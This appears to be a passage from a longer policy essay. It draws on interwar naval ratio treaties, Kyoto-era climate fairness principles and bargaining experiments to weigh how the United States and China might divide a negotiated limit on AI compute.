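The best-known unequal ratio in arms control also began with existing holdings. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or building new capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), then the most powerful warships. On 12 November the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with a complete plan to end the competition, which appears in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). The three powers would stop building capital ships for at least ten years, scrap many of those they had, and keep the rest in proportion to their existing strength.

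The United States would give up 30 ships, Britain 23 and Japan 25, some of which existed only on paper. The resulting ratio was 10:10:6, usually written as 5:5:3. According to *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985), Hughes believed that demands would escalate without end if each power argued from its own needs. Any government can find a coastline, a trade route or a colony that needs more ships. Using existing strength as the basis gave the delegates a single figure to argue about. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes the proposal as an "anchor" for the rest of the talks.

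Hughes presented the ratio as a fact he had observed. "We have not selected a ratio for Japan," he wrote in a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. But in the same telegram he put Japan's existing strength nearer to 10 to 5, and said the United States had offered 10 to 6 to be generous. Papers Past's *Limited Navies*, a press report from the conference, put Japan's existing strength at 45 to 60 tons for every 100 American tons, depending on the method of counting. Hughes chose the round number at the top of that range. His method also counted partly built ships, which probably helped the United States, since it had 15 under construction and Japan had five.

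One of those five caused the hardest dispute over measurement. Hughes classed the battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished, so Japan would have to scrap it. Japan insisted that it was complete and eventually kept it. The United States and Britain then raised their own totals to preserve the ratio. The United States could finish two new battleships and scrap two older ones, which increased its tonnage from 500,650 to 525,850, and Britain could build two new ships. The negotiators found it easier to change the limits than to reopen the ratio.

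The five powers at the conference signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets these limits on the tonnage that each could eventually replace:

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 100% |
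| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 44% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 44% |

The carrier limits are good evidence that the ratio had become a focal point. The three leading powers used 5:5:3 again, even though existing carrier strength can hardly have determined the figures. Carriers were so new that the treaty classed all existing ones as experimental.

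Equality mattered even in this unequal treaty. Britain had the world's strongest navy but accepted parity with the United States, largely because it could not afford to compete with American shipyards. France demanded the right to build ten 35,000-ton battleships to match the strength of Japan's fleet, but dropped the claim within days, The Spectator (1921) reported. It ended up with exactly half that tonnage. Italy would accept a navy of almost any size as long as it equalled France's, according to the Auckland Star's *France Accepts Ratio* (1921). France had feared that others would settle the principle without it. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records the French ambassador's worry that this principle would later count against his country.

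### Why Japan settled for 60%

Japan's naval planners wanted at least 70% of American strength, and its delegates asked for a ratio of 10 to 7. Under the final limits, the difference between 60% and 70% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

The head of the delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, thought Japan would do worse without a deal. On 1 December he cabled Tokyo that if the conference failed, a naval race would push Japan below the 60% ratio it was resisting. He had good reason to think so, because Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915, to almost a third of national spending, and the economy was shrinking. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* quotes him as saying, "I am at my wit's end."

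The United States could have outbuilt Japan, but it might not have chosen to. Congress had voted overwhelmingly for a conference to cut naval spending. Harding, who wanted a large navy, told a friendly journalist that if the other powers refused to agree, "the United States is going to go to it". In The National Interest's account, a foreign refusal would have helped him get the ships approved by Congress. Rejecting the deal might therefore have ended American reluctance to build, so Japan couldn't rely on that reluctance.

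Refusal would also have isolated Japan. Its alliance with Britain was about to expire, and both Britain and the United States supported the ratio. According to a telegram published by the State Department, Japan's foreign minister told the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, that the country must not be isolated.

Hughes knew much of this because American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables. On 28 November, Herbert Yardley's bureau, known as the Black Chamber, intercepted Tokyo's instructions to its delegates. The delegates were to seek 10 to 7 and, if that failed, 10 to 6.5. After that they could accept 10 to 6, if Japan kept the *Mutsu* and the powers agreed to limit fortifications in the Pacific. They were to avoid Hughes's original terms if possible. Hughes had little reason to offer 6.5 once he knew Japan's delegates could accept 6 on those conditions.

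Accounts differ on how much the cables mattered. The U.S. Army says that knowing Japan's lowest acceptable ratio put the United States in a powerful position. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) describes the decrypts as of "mixed importance", because some arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed, but credits them with helping to bring Japan down to its minimum. Markle argues that they mostly confirmed what Hughes already intended. Hughes had proposed 10 to 6 before the conference began to discuss numbers, and he never moved from it. His ambassador in Tokyo also told him that Japan wanted an agreement and that large concessions were unnecessary. Markle seems right about the origin of the ratio, but the cables may still have made Hughes more confident in refusing to split the difference.

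In return, Japan got an agreement that the three powers would build no new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, including the American territories of Guam and the Philippines. Without strong bases there, an American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan early in a war, so a Japanese fleet 60% as large could still dominate the western Pacific. Katō later told Tokyo that if the fortification clauses collapsed, the 60% ratio would in theory collapse too. One critic, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), dismissed the argument over whether the ratio should be 60% or 70% as "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective.

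Hughes gave up little by making the concession, because he expected Congress to refuse to pay for the bases anyway. It also gave Katō something to show the Japanese public besides a lower ratio.

### How the ratio ended

The Washington limits on total tonnage covered only capital ships and carriers, so the powers soon began to compete in cruisers. In London in 1930 they extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and Japan again asked for 70% of the American tonnage. It received 60% in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and parity in submarines. Across these types, Japan could have 367,050 tons to the United States' 526,200, or just under 70%. The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, which kept Japan's actual share of that type above 60% for the life of the treaty. All the parties put off replacing capital ships until after 1936,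 under Article 1 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text from NavWeaps).

Japan had come very close to its overall target, yet the treaty caused a political crisis at home. Opponents objected mainly to the 60% ratio for heavy cruisers. The chief of the Naval General Staff, Katō Kanji, objected that the government had overridden the navy on a question of national defence. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through, and Hamaguchi died of his wounds the following year. Over the next few years, officers who opposed the treaties forced many who supported them out of senior navy posts.

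By 1934 the Japanese government was rejecting ratios altogether. Foreign Minister Hirota Kōki told parliament that he doubted "whether it is rational to limit naval strength by ratios", according to another State Department telegram. That autumn, Japan proposed a *common upper limit*, an equal ceiling on the total size of each of the largest navies, within which each country could build what it needed. The United States and Britain refused. They had to defend several oceans while Japan could concentrate its fleet in one, so equal navies would have given Japan a large advantage close to home.

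In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. It walked out of a second London conference in January 1936, after the other powers again rejected the common upper limit. The old limits expired at the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that restricted the size of ships and guns but set no ratios. Even its 14-inch limit on battleship guns depended on the other Washington signatories accepting it, according to the text at the National Library of New Zealand.

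Japan left partly because of status. The 5:5:3 ratio publicly ranked it below Britain and the United States, and Hirota's objection suggests that a slightly better ratio would not have satisfied his government. But the ratio was just as humiliating in 1922, when Japan accepted it, so resentment alone doesn't explain why Japan left when it did.

Actual naval strength had also diverged from the treaty ratios. Hughes had insisted that the United States must build up to its limits, but for years it did not, while Japan built close to its own. In March 1934 Congress authorised a navy of full treaty size, so Japan could expect its real share to fall if it stayed in the treaty, which made staying less attractive.

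Leaving the treaty was still a bad bet for Japan, and Katō Tomosaburō's forecast about a naval race proved correct. In 1940 Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships of all types, more than four times the capital-ship tonnage that Japan had accepted in 1922. The Japanese navy hoped to make up for having fewer ships by building better ones, and in 1934 it began designing battleships nearly twice as large as the treaty allowed.

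Domestic politics probably mattered most, because it determined who judged the alternatives. At Washington, Katō Tomosaburō had treated American industry as the reason to accept a limit. Katō Kanji, then one of his advisers, argued that Japan needed a higher ratio in peacetime because the United States could expand its fleet so quickly in a war. Tomosaburō died in 1923, and by 1934 people who thought like Kanji were setting naval policy. The invasion of Manchuria in 1931 and Japan's break with the League of Nations had also weakened those who wanted to cooperate with the West. The United States still had its industrial strength, but that no longer persuaded Japan's leaders to accept a lower ratio.

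### Germany's 35%

In June 1935, a few months after Japan gave notice, Britain and Nazi Germany agreed that the German navy could have up to 35% of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. The limit for submarines was 45%, though in some circumstances Germany could have as many as Britain.

Germany accepted this much lower share because it was a large increase. The Treaty of Versailles had allowed it only a handful of old battleships and no submarines. Hitler proposed the 35% figure himself, in a speech the month before. Britain expected Germany to rebuild its fleet anyway, and preferred a known limit to none. It didn't wait for France, also a party to Versailles, to consent.

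The agreement based Germany's limit on Britain's existing strength, not Germany's own. Like a high equal ceiling, it left the follower free to build for years. Germany was still well short of 35% in surface ships when war broke out in 1939. Hitler had renounced the agreement that April, less than four years after the two governments had called the ratio permanent.

### What a ratio seems to need

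These cases suggest that a weaker side will sign an unequal limit under four conditions. First, both sides accept a measure and roughly agree on its results. Second, the weaker side can see that it would probably do even worse by racing. Third, it is compensated on something other than the ratio. Fourth, the limit has an end date, so the weaker side does not have to accept a lower rank forever.

The unequal missile limits of 1972 belong in the comparison too. In that case the United States was the side with the lower number.

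| Agreement | Measure | Prospects without a deal for the side taking less | Compensation | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Capital-ship and carrier tonnage | Its chief delegate expected less than 60% | Ban on new Pacific bases | To the end of 1936 or later |
| London, 1930 | Tonnage of each type of ship | Worse in the government's view, but naval leaders disagreed | Higher shares in smaller ships | To the end of 1936 |
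| Anglo-German, 1935 | Total tonnage | Could build, but in breach of Versailles | Release from Versailles limits | None |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | A growing Soviet lead in launchers | No limits on bombers or warheads | Five years |

All four agreements had a measure and some compensation, and in three of them the government that accepted the smaller share had fairly clear grounds to expect a worse outcome without a deal. Germany's grounds for expecting this are doubtful because it was already rearming in defiance of Versailles. Its agreement also had no end date, so a limited term is evidently not essential.

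Four agreements are too few to establish these conditions, especially since the conditions come from the same four agreements. But researchers could test them on other negotiations. If the first condition is right, talks about ratios should usually fail when the two sides' counts remain far apart. If the second is right, the weaker side's internal forecasts should show its position getting worse without a deal. To test the other two, researchers would need to compare offers of similar ratios with and without compensation or an end date. They would also need to include talks that failed.

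An agreement can meet all four conditions at signing and later stop meeting them. The Japanese government of 1922 believed it would lose a race, but the navy's leaders in 1934 were willing to risk one. The treaty's end date then let them leave lawfully.

### How compute compares

The United States and China don't yet have an agreed measure of compute. The Washington treaty listed all 70 capital ships that the navies could keep in about three pages. AI chips number in the millions, and estimates of China's stock are uncertain. Negotiators could copy Hughes and choose the plausible figure most generous to the follower. With the April estimates, that would mean 9 to 1 instead of 12 to 1.

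That ratio would still be far more unequal than any of the precedents. Japan accepted 60% of the American limit, Germany accepted 35% of British tonnage, and France and Italy accepted a third of the American limit for capital ships. China would be accepting about a ninth. The quiz players had a starting ratio of only 2 to 1. We can't tell from this evidence whether existing holdings would still seem an acceptable basis at 9 to 1. There is some reason to doubt it, because a side allowed so little may see hardly any difference between the deal and defeat.

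China could also deny that the United States earned its lead fairly. Students who lost the quiz had answered the same questions as the winners, but Chinese negotiators could point out that American export controls had kept their stock of chips down, and that a limit based on existing stocks would reward the United States for those controls. Japan had no similar complaint in 1921, because no other power had restricted steel supplies to its shipyards to hold back its fleet.

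The second condition is closer to being met. If McGuire's estimates are right and China can get only the chips Huawei makes, its share of combined compute will shrink without a deal. Katō Tomosaburō made essentially the same argument to Tokyo about ships. The United States is also already building data centres very quickly, so China has less reason than Japan had to hope that its rival will decide not to race. But Chinese leaders may expect their chipmakers to catch up, or their developers to do more with less compute. Officials in Beijing could also reason like Katō Kanji and treat American capacity as grounds for demanding a higher limit.

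Compensation would be harder to find than in 1921, when Hughes could offer something that Japan valued and his own side could easily give up. The United States would give up little by promising to keep selling H200 chips, but the promise may not be worth much to China either, if orders are as scarce as Bessent says. Chinese chipmakers would probably value advanced manufacturing equipment more, which is why American officials would be very reluctant to offer it. The United States could provide access to its finished models at little expense, as in Goldstein and Salib's proposal for a joint laboratory, but it could lose much of its lead in capability by doing so.

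The two governments could easily write an end date into an agreement, but would have to choose it carefully. Capital ships took years to build and served for about two decades, so a ten-year pause was short by naval standards, but chip stocks can multiply within a few years. China might accept a 9 to 1 ratio for two years but refuse it for fifteen. The United States would then have to consider that China could spend those two years building chip factories so that it was ready to expand its chip stock as soon as the limit expired.

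## Fairness principles from climate negotiations

Grandfathering is one of several principles a government could cite in asking for a particular limit. Climate negotiators have argued about such principles for more than thirty years because they have to decide how much each country may emit. In a negotiation over compute, American and Chinese officials could borrow most of the climate negotiators' arguments.

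### Six principles and two countries

A *fairness principle* is a general rule for how much each party should bear or receive. Three of the main principles divide the allowance itself. Under equality of states, every country gets the same limit. Under equal shares per person, a country with 5% of the population gets 5% of the total. The third is grandfathering, which climate writers often call "sovereignty". That name is confusing because a diplomat could just as well use it to argue for equal limits.

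The other three principles divide the burden of cutting. Under ability to pay, richer countries bear more of the cost, for example in proportion to their gross domestic product (GDP). Under historical responsibility, a country pays according to its past emissions. A principle of need spares countries too poor to give anything up. *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) treats equal shares per person, grandfathering, ability to pay and "polluter pays" as the four rules that dominate the climate debate. Under "polluter pays", each country bears costs in proportion to its emissions. If past emissions count too, it becomes a rule of historical responsibility.

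To apply these principles to compute, suppose the United States and China agree to reduce their combined total from 100 units to 80. The United States starts with 91 units and China with 9, based on the April estimate of 10 to 1. China has about 1.4 billion people and the United States about 340 million. China's economy produces roughly $21 trillion a year and the US economy roughly $32 trillion, at market exchange rates.

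| Principle | How it works here | US limit | Chinese limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of states | Same limit for both | 40 | 40 |
| Equal shares per person | Limits in proportion to population | 16 | 64 |
| Grandfathering | Limits in proportion to present compute | 73 | 7 |
| Ability to pay | Cuts in proportion to GDP | 79 | 1 |
| Historical responsibility | The United States makes the whole cut, if it is held solely responsible | 71 | 9 |
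| Need | The poorer country is exempt from cuts | 71 | 9 |

China's limit ranges from 1 to 64 units depending on the principle, so these principles could justify almost any split. China would do best under equal shares per person. The United States would do best under ability to pay, even though poorer countries usually invoke that principle against richer ones. This is because China has about 40% of the two countries' combined GDP but only 9% of their compute, so bearing 40% of the cut would take almost all of its compute. Adjusted for purchasing power, China's economy is the larger, and its share of the cut would exceed all the compute it has.

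The result also depends on whether GDP is used to divide the burden or the entitlement. If the two countries divided the 80 units they keep in proportion to GDP, rather than the 20 they give up, China would get 32 units instead of 1.

Historical responsibility has no clear counterpart in AI. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so coal that Britain burned in 1900 is still warming the planet. Old training runs helped produce today's models, but they leave nothing comparable behind. China could argue that American companies started the race and should pay to end it, but the two sides would have no measured quantity of past harm to divide.

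Need is just as hard to apply. People need some energy to cook and keep warm, but nobody has established how much compute a country needs. Income is a possible substitute, since output per person is about six times as high in the United States as in China. But a government that wants recognition as an equal power may not want to base its claim on being poor. In September 2025, China said it would no longer seek special treatment as a developing country in new World Trade Organization negotiations.

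Equal shares per person would require a bigger change for compute than for carbon. In 2002, the United States emitted about 10 times as much carbon per person as developing countries, according to figures that Lange and colleagues used. It now has about 41 times as much compute per person as China. The principle would also set an awkward precedent for China, because India has more people and could demand a higher limit than either China or the United States.

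### How Kyoto ended up without a formula

Governments tried to turn principles like these into numbers in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. They had decided in Berlin in 1995 that only developed countries would take on new commitments, but they still had to choose between a uniform percentage cut and different targets for different countries.

At first the European Union, the United States, the small island states and the G77 and China (the developing countries' group) supported a uniform cut. The EU proposed that every developed country emit 15% less in 2010 than in 1990. Australia, Japan, Norway, Iceland and Switzerland wanted *differentiated* targets, which vary with national circumstances.

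Those who wanted differentiation disagreed about which circumstances should count. Australia, a large coal exporter with a growing population, wanted easier targets for countries with fast population growth and exports that depend on fossil fuels. Norway and Iceland, which have abundant hydropower, wanted easier targets for countries that already used a lot of renewable energy. France, with its nuclear power stations, had earlier suggested a target based on emissions per person. These criteria were all defensible, but they also suited the governments that proposed them.

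The EU weakened its case for uniformity by planning to divide its 15% cut unequally among its 15 members. Under its March 1997 plan, Luxembourg would cut its emissions by 30% while Portugal could increase them by 40%. Australia responded by proposing targets for all developed countries that ranged from a 30% cut to a 40% increase. The EU replied that it had struggled to agree on such a division even among its own members, so the whole developed world would find it harder still.

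The chairman of the negotiations, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada Oyuela, listed all the proposed criteria in an annex to the draft. Nobody could reduce them to a formula, so he deleted them. He asked countries to send him their targets by three in the afternoon on 9 December, and when no new ones arrived, he wrote his own list. He based it on earlier pledges, what he had heard about each government's position, and how large a total cut he thought he could get. At the final session he left the column of targets blank and invited delegations to bring their numbers to the podium.

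| Party | Its own proposal | Estrada's list | Final target, compared with 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | −15% | −8% | −8% |
| United States | 0% | −5% | −7% |
| Japan | −5% | −4.5% | −6% |
| Canada | −3% | −5% | −6% |
| Australia | None formally | +5% | +8% |

Of the 41 parties with targets, 32 kept the number Estrada had given them, and most of these were European countries with the same 8% cut. Like the mediator in Schelling's puzzle about the lost $16, Estrada had no power to impose his numbers, but he gave the parties something to expect of each other. He had also said he wanted the big economies to have comparable rates, and the EU, the United States and Japan finished within two percentage points of one another. So rough equality survived among the largest emitters, even though the negotiators had given up on a uniform target.

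The EU divided its 8% cut among its members in 1998. Luxembourg had to cut its emissions by 28% and Germany by 21%, France had to hold its emissions level, and Portugal could increase its emissions by 27%. The members could accept such different targets partly because, unlike the United States and China, they already belonged to a union that moved money between them and settled many other matters together.

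Similar percentages also hid very different amounts of work, because most countries had to measure their cuts from 1990. (A few former communist countries could use an earlier baseline.) By 2002, American carbon emissions were about 15% above their 1990 level, while European emissions were about 5% below it and Russian ones 35% below, after the collapse of Soviet industry. To reach its target from there, the United States would have needed a cut of about 19% and Europe one of about 3%. Russia, whose target was 0%, could have increased its emissions by half. (These figures cover carbon only, and count Eastern Europe with the EU.)

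The baseline would matter even more for compute, which grows much faster than emissions did. If a country's stock of chips grew by 50% a year, a limit 7% below its level two years earlier would require the country to give up 59% of its chips.

### What the Senate demanded

The agreement to exempt developing countries had already met opposition in Washington. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution set two conditions for signing any climate agreement. The agreement could not seriously harm the American economy, and if it set new limits for developed countries, it also had to include "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce" emissions for developing countries in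 the same period.

The senators were not asking for equal cuts, since a developing country could have met the first condition by accepting a ceiling well above its current emissions. According to IISD's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997), the American delegation at Kyoto suggested targets of this kind, which would have let developing countries' emissions grow by a set amount. But the G77 and China had spent the final months before the conference rejecting anything that looked like a new commitment. The United States signed the protocol in 1998, but President Bill Clinton never sent it to the Senate. His successor, George W. Bush, rejected it in 2001 and called its targets "arbitrary and not based upon science".

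As Biniaz points out in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, the resolution also applied to later climate agreements. It does not apply to AI, but the Senate would have to approve a treaty on compute by a two-thirds majority, and senators might well set similar conditions. An equal ceiling, a freeze and a fixed ratio would all meet the first condition, since each would bind China from the start, even if China's limit was far above what it had. An exemption for China on grounds of need or historical responsibility would not. The second condition would be a bigger obstacle to an equal ceiling of 50 units than to one of 200, because a ceiling of 50 would make American companies give up almost half of their chips.

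### Contraction and convergence

The climate proposal known as *contraction and convergence* combined two rival principles by applying them at different times. Total emissions would fall each year, while each country's share would move from its present level to an equal share per person by an agreed date. India promoted the idea, and it was received favourably in Germany and Britain, according to *C&C in Garnaut Report*, an extract from a climate review led by the Australian economist Ross Garnaut. Supporters argued that it met the Senate's first condition, because developing countries would accept limits in the same period as developed countries.

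The American share of compute would start at 91% and fall to about 20%. If it fell by the same amount every year for 20 years, the split would be 55 to 45 after 10 years, and China would overtake the United States during the twelfth year. An American government is very unlikely to sign an agreement with that end point.

The two countries could keep the method but choose a different end point, such as equal shares for each state. The American share would then fall from 91% to 50%. If the total also grew from 100 to 182 units over the same period, both countries would finish with 91 units, the amount the United States had at the start. This would spare the leader a large cut on the day of signing and give the follower a date for parity. The two countries would still have to bargain, mainly over the speed of convergence, because a slow schedule is close to grandfathering and a fast one is close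 to an equal ceiling.

Climate negotiators never adopted contraction and convergence. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they stopped looking for a common formula and let each country choose its own pledge. This was less of a break with Kyoto than it seems. *Politicization conflicts in global climate governance* notes that governments also set their own targets at Kyoto, where they wrote down their numbers in the final hours and handed them in without further discussion.

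The Paris Agreement's self-chosen pledges attracted almost every country, but Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) point out in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* that the pledges fell well short of what the agreement's two-degree goal required. The United States has also left the agreement twice. If the United States and China each announced their own limit on compute, they could avoid arguing about fairness, but each would have good reason to choose a limit it expected to stay under anyway.

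### Do principles change the outcome?

Lange and colleagues tested whether governments first decide what they want and then look for a principle that justifies it. They first estimated what each rule would cost the EU, the United States, Russia, and the G77 and China in 2020, assuming the same total cut in emissions and that countries could trade permits.

Most of the disagreement came from one rule, equal shares per person. The United States would have less than 5% of the world's people, but 19% of its economic output, 21% of its carbon emissions and 27% of the carbon emitted since 1860. Equal shares per person were therefore the most expensive rule for the United States. They were also the most expensive for the EU and Russia, but the cheapest for the G77 and China, with 81% of the people and about half of the emissions.

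In 2004 the researchers emailed about 1,500 people involved in climate policy and got 230 replies. They asked how strongly each of the four parties would support each rule. The table shows the percentage of respondents who expected high or very high support.

| Party | Equal shares per person | Equal percentage cuts | Polluter pays | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 40% | 51% | 78% | 56% |
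| G77 and China | 60% | 29% | 61% | 66% |
| Russia | 31% | 54% | 43% | 53% |
| United States | 36% | 61% | 41% | 30% |

Respondents expected the EU and Russia to support a rule less the more it would cost them. This pattern does not hold for the United States or the G77 and China. Ability to pay was the cheapest rule for the United States, yet respondents expected it to support that rule least. This is weaker evidence against self-interest than it looks, because the three cheapest rules would cost the United States almost the same, and ability to pay was the cheapest only if developing economies grew as fast as forecast. Respondents expected the G77 and China to support polluter pays and ability to pay about as much as equal shares per person, although both would cost them far more. Their support for polluter pays would make sense if the rule counted emissions since 1860.

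A more basic weakness of the survey is that it measured what people thought governments wanted. Only about 4% of respondents lived in the United States and fewer than 1% in Russia. Respondents who assumed governments were selfish could have inferred each government's position from its interests, which would produce the same pattern. The proposals for differentiated targets before Kyoto are better evidence because governments made them officially, and each government asked for easier treatment of countries like itself.

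Respondents were also less likely to attribute self-interest to their own side. An earlier version of the study, *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues), reports that 97% of EU respondents thought material self-interest played an important role in the position of the G77 and China, compared with 75% of respondents from the G77 and China. For the EU's position, the figures were 52% among EU respondents and 71% among those from the G77 and China. In talks on AI limits, American and Chinese negotiators would probably also see their own principles as fairer than the other side's, and they might be sincere.

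But a government can choose a principle selfishly and still gain from it. The earlier version includes a model of how this might work. Each side pulls the outcome towards itself, and its pull is

power ÷ share + weight × (fair share − share).

Here, "share" is a side's share of the gains from a deal, "fair share" is the share a principle would give it, and "weight" is how much force the principle has in the talks. The outcome is the point where the two pulls are equal.

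Suppose the leader and the follower each have a power of 0.5. Without any principles, they split the gains equally. If the follower invokes a principle that would give it 80%, with a weight of 1, the leader's share falls to about 40%. If the leader replies with a principle that would give it 90%, with the same weight, its share recovers to about 52%. The two principles almost cancel out, but either side would have got less by staying silent. In talks between two parties, each should always back the principles that favour it. With more parties, a government may back a principle that hurts it if that principle hurts a powerful rival more.

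The model assumes that principles have some force rather than showing it. The students who lost the quiz in Vienna are better evidence, since most of them accepted less than half although they could have blocked any deal. Kyoto is also evidence, because although principles had little effect on the targets of developed countries, the principle that rich countries should act first determined which countries had targets at all. It exempted China and every other developing country from limits, which made the agreement unacceptable to the US Senate.

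### One commitment for everyone

Some economists think climate negotiators should have bargained over one number that applies to every country, such as a minimum price for emitting a ton of carbon, instead of a separate number for each. When each country has its own cap, every government tries to raise its own and lower the others'. With a common price, a government that asks for a lower price for itself also lowers it for everyone else, and so gets less protection from climate change. A uniform price also achieves a given cut in emissions at the lowest total cost, since everyone makes the cuts that are cheaper than paying it.

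Schmidt and Ockenfels tested this idea in Munich in 2018 with 500 participants. In their main experiment, groups of four decided how much of their own money to invest in a common project. The players had different budgets and benefited from the project to different degrees. Two of them got back 0.4 units for each unit anyone invested, so either one would lose 0.6 units by investing one unit alone. If all four players invested one unit each, that player would get back 1.6 units and gain 0.6.

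Before investing, the players could join a three-minute negotiation over the computer network. Each group used one of three designs:

- **Individual commitments:** each player committed only to an amount for himself, as in Paris.
- **A complex common commitment:** the players had to agree unanimously on a list of amounts, one for each of them, as governments had attempted at Kyoto.
- **A uniform common commitment:** each player proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal bound all who had joined.

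The table gives the average results as percentages of the level that would have been best for the group.

| Design | Commitment, when binding | Investment, when binding | Investment, when not binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 40% | 45% | 34% |
| Complex common | 33% | 48% | 34% |
| Uniform common | 73% | 83% | 52% |

The uniform commitment worked better without enforcement than the other two did with it. It also gained the most from enforcement, which raised investment by 31 percentage points, compared with 11 and 14 for the others. The complex commitment failed mainly because players could not agree. Only 43% of those negotiations produced a deal, although the deals were ambitious, at 87% of the best level. Most players said afterwards that they hadn't needed more time.

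Part of this success came from the voting rule. Under the uniform design, the lowest proposal took effect automatically, so talks could not fail, while the complex design let any player block a deal. To test whether differences between the players were the problem, Schmidt and Ockenfels ran another version with four identical players, which made equal investments an obvious choice under either design. Investment was then 57% under the uniform common commitment and 58% under the complex one. Schmidt and Ockenfels conclude that the complex negotiations had mainly lacked a focal point. That may be right, but the gap closed mostly because investment under the uniform commitment fell from 83% to 57%, while investment under the complex one rose by only 10 points.

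### Cutting emissions and cutting compute

Schmidt and Ockenfels mention disarmament as another area where countries must negotiate contributions to a public good, but their result does not support an equal ceiling on compute. The players in their uniform design committed to give up the same minimum amount, whatever they had to begin with. If the leader has 90 units of compute and the follower has 10, the closest equivalent is for both to cut the same number of units, which is the version of equality that most favours the leader. An equal ceiling of 50 units would require only the leader to cut, so it is not a uniform contribution. Schmidt and Ockenfels also suggest that a uniform proportional rule may suit some problems better, which for compute could mean an equal percentage cut.

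Compute also differs from emissions because a country that gives it up loses power relative to its rival. As an invented example, suppose a side that gives up one unit loses benefits worth 1 but makes the world safer by an amount worth 0.7 to each side. Climate negotiators face roughly this problem. Now suppose each unit given up also shifts relative power, so the side that cuts loses a further 0.5 and its rival gains 0.5.

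| Who cuts one unit | Result for this side without relative power | Result for this side with relative power |
|---|---|---|
| Only this side | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Both sides | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Only the other side | +0.7 | +1.2 |

A joint cut is worth the same for compute as for emissions, because the shifts in power cancel out. But the gain from secretly breaking the agreement rises from 0.3 for emissions to 0.8 for compute. The case for a common commitment therefore also applies to compute, as long as each side can check that the other is complying. In the experiment, the uniform commitment did best even without enforcement, but those players gained nothing from another player's loss.

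The shifts cancel only if both sides measure power the same way. Equal unit cuts are neutral if power depends on the gap between the two sides, and equal percentage cuts are neutral if it depends on their ratio. An equal ceiling is not neutral under any measure when the sides start at 90 and 10, because it only moves them closer together, so the follower would want it and the leader would expect something in return.

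The closest equivalent to a carbon price would be a common tax on chips or on their use. Both governments could charge the same rate without first agreeing on a ratio or counting each other's stocks. But a government that taxes AI laboratories can return the money through subsidies, and one that runs its own AI project only pays itself. A carbon price has the same loophole, but a government has a much stronger motive to use it when the subsidised activity might give it a decisive advantage over a rival.

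Emissions trading has no safe equivalent under a limit on compute. A poor country can sell spare emission permits to a rich one without harming the climate, because total emissions stay within the same cap. Countries can therefore allocate permits on one principle and let trading determine where the cuts take place. If China sold part of its compute allowance to American companies, the sale would widen the American lead that the limit was supposed to contain. The two governments would probably have to prohibit such sales, so the negotiated allocation would also determine how much compute each could have.

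The argument for equal shares per person is also weaker for compute. In climate negotiations, its supporters can say that nobody made the atmosphere, so everyone has the same claim to it. But companies make chips and other companies buy them, so an American negotiator could answer that there is no common stock to share out. China would have a stronger argument if it pointed to the danger, because an AI catastrophe would harm people in both countries, including the 1.4 billion in China, who own very little of the world's compute. That is a good reason for China to have a say in the total, but not a basis for deciding how to divide it.

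## How a formula fares when relative strength changes

Two governments dividing compute have to fix the numbers when they sign, whatever principle they use, but their relative strength will keep changing afterward. Japan accepted 60% of the American naval limit in 1922 and left the treaty once its leaders saw their prospects differently. A limit on compute could go out of date sooner because chip stocks grow quickly.

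### Why a promise may not hold

Suppose the follower agrees to take a quarter of the benefits of a deal permanently. If it catches up a few years later, it can threaten to go back to racing unless it gets half, and no court can hold it to its earlier promise. The leader can foresee this, so it may choose to race now, while it is ahead. Both sides would have preferred the original deal if they could have relied on it.

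This is a *commitment problem*, one of two main reasons that *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives for wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. A declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it is well informed, trusts the other side's motives and expects no attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have had good reason to push harder there, so the promise would not have been credible. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

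Compute adds a difficulty because it is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use the advantage they gave him to demand more. Similarly, an agreement that let the follower grow from 10 units of compute to 50 would improve the follower's chances in any later race.

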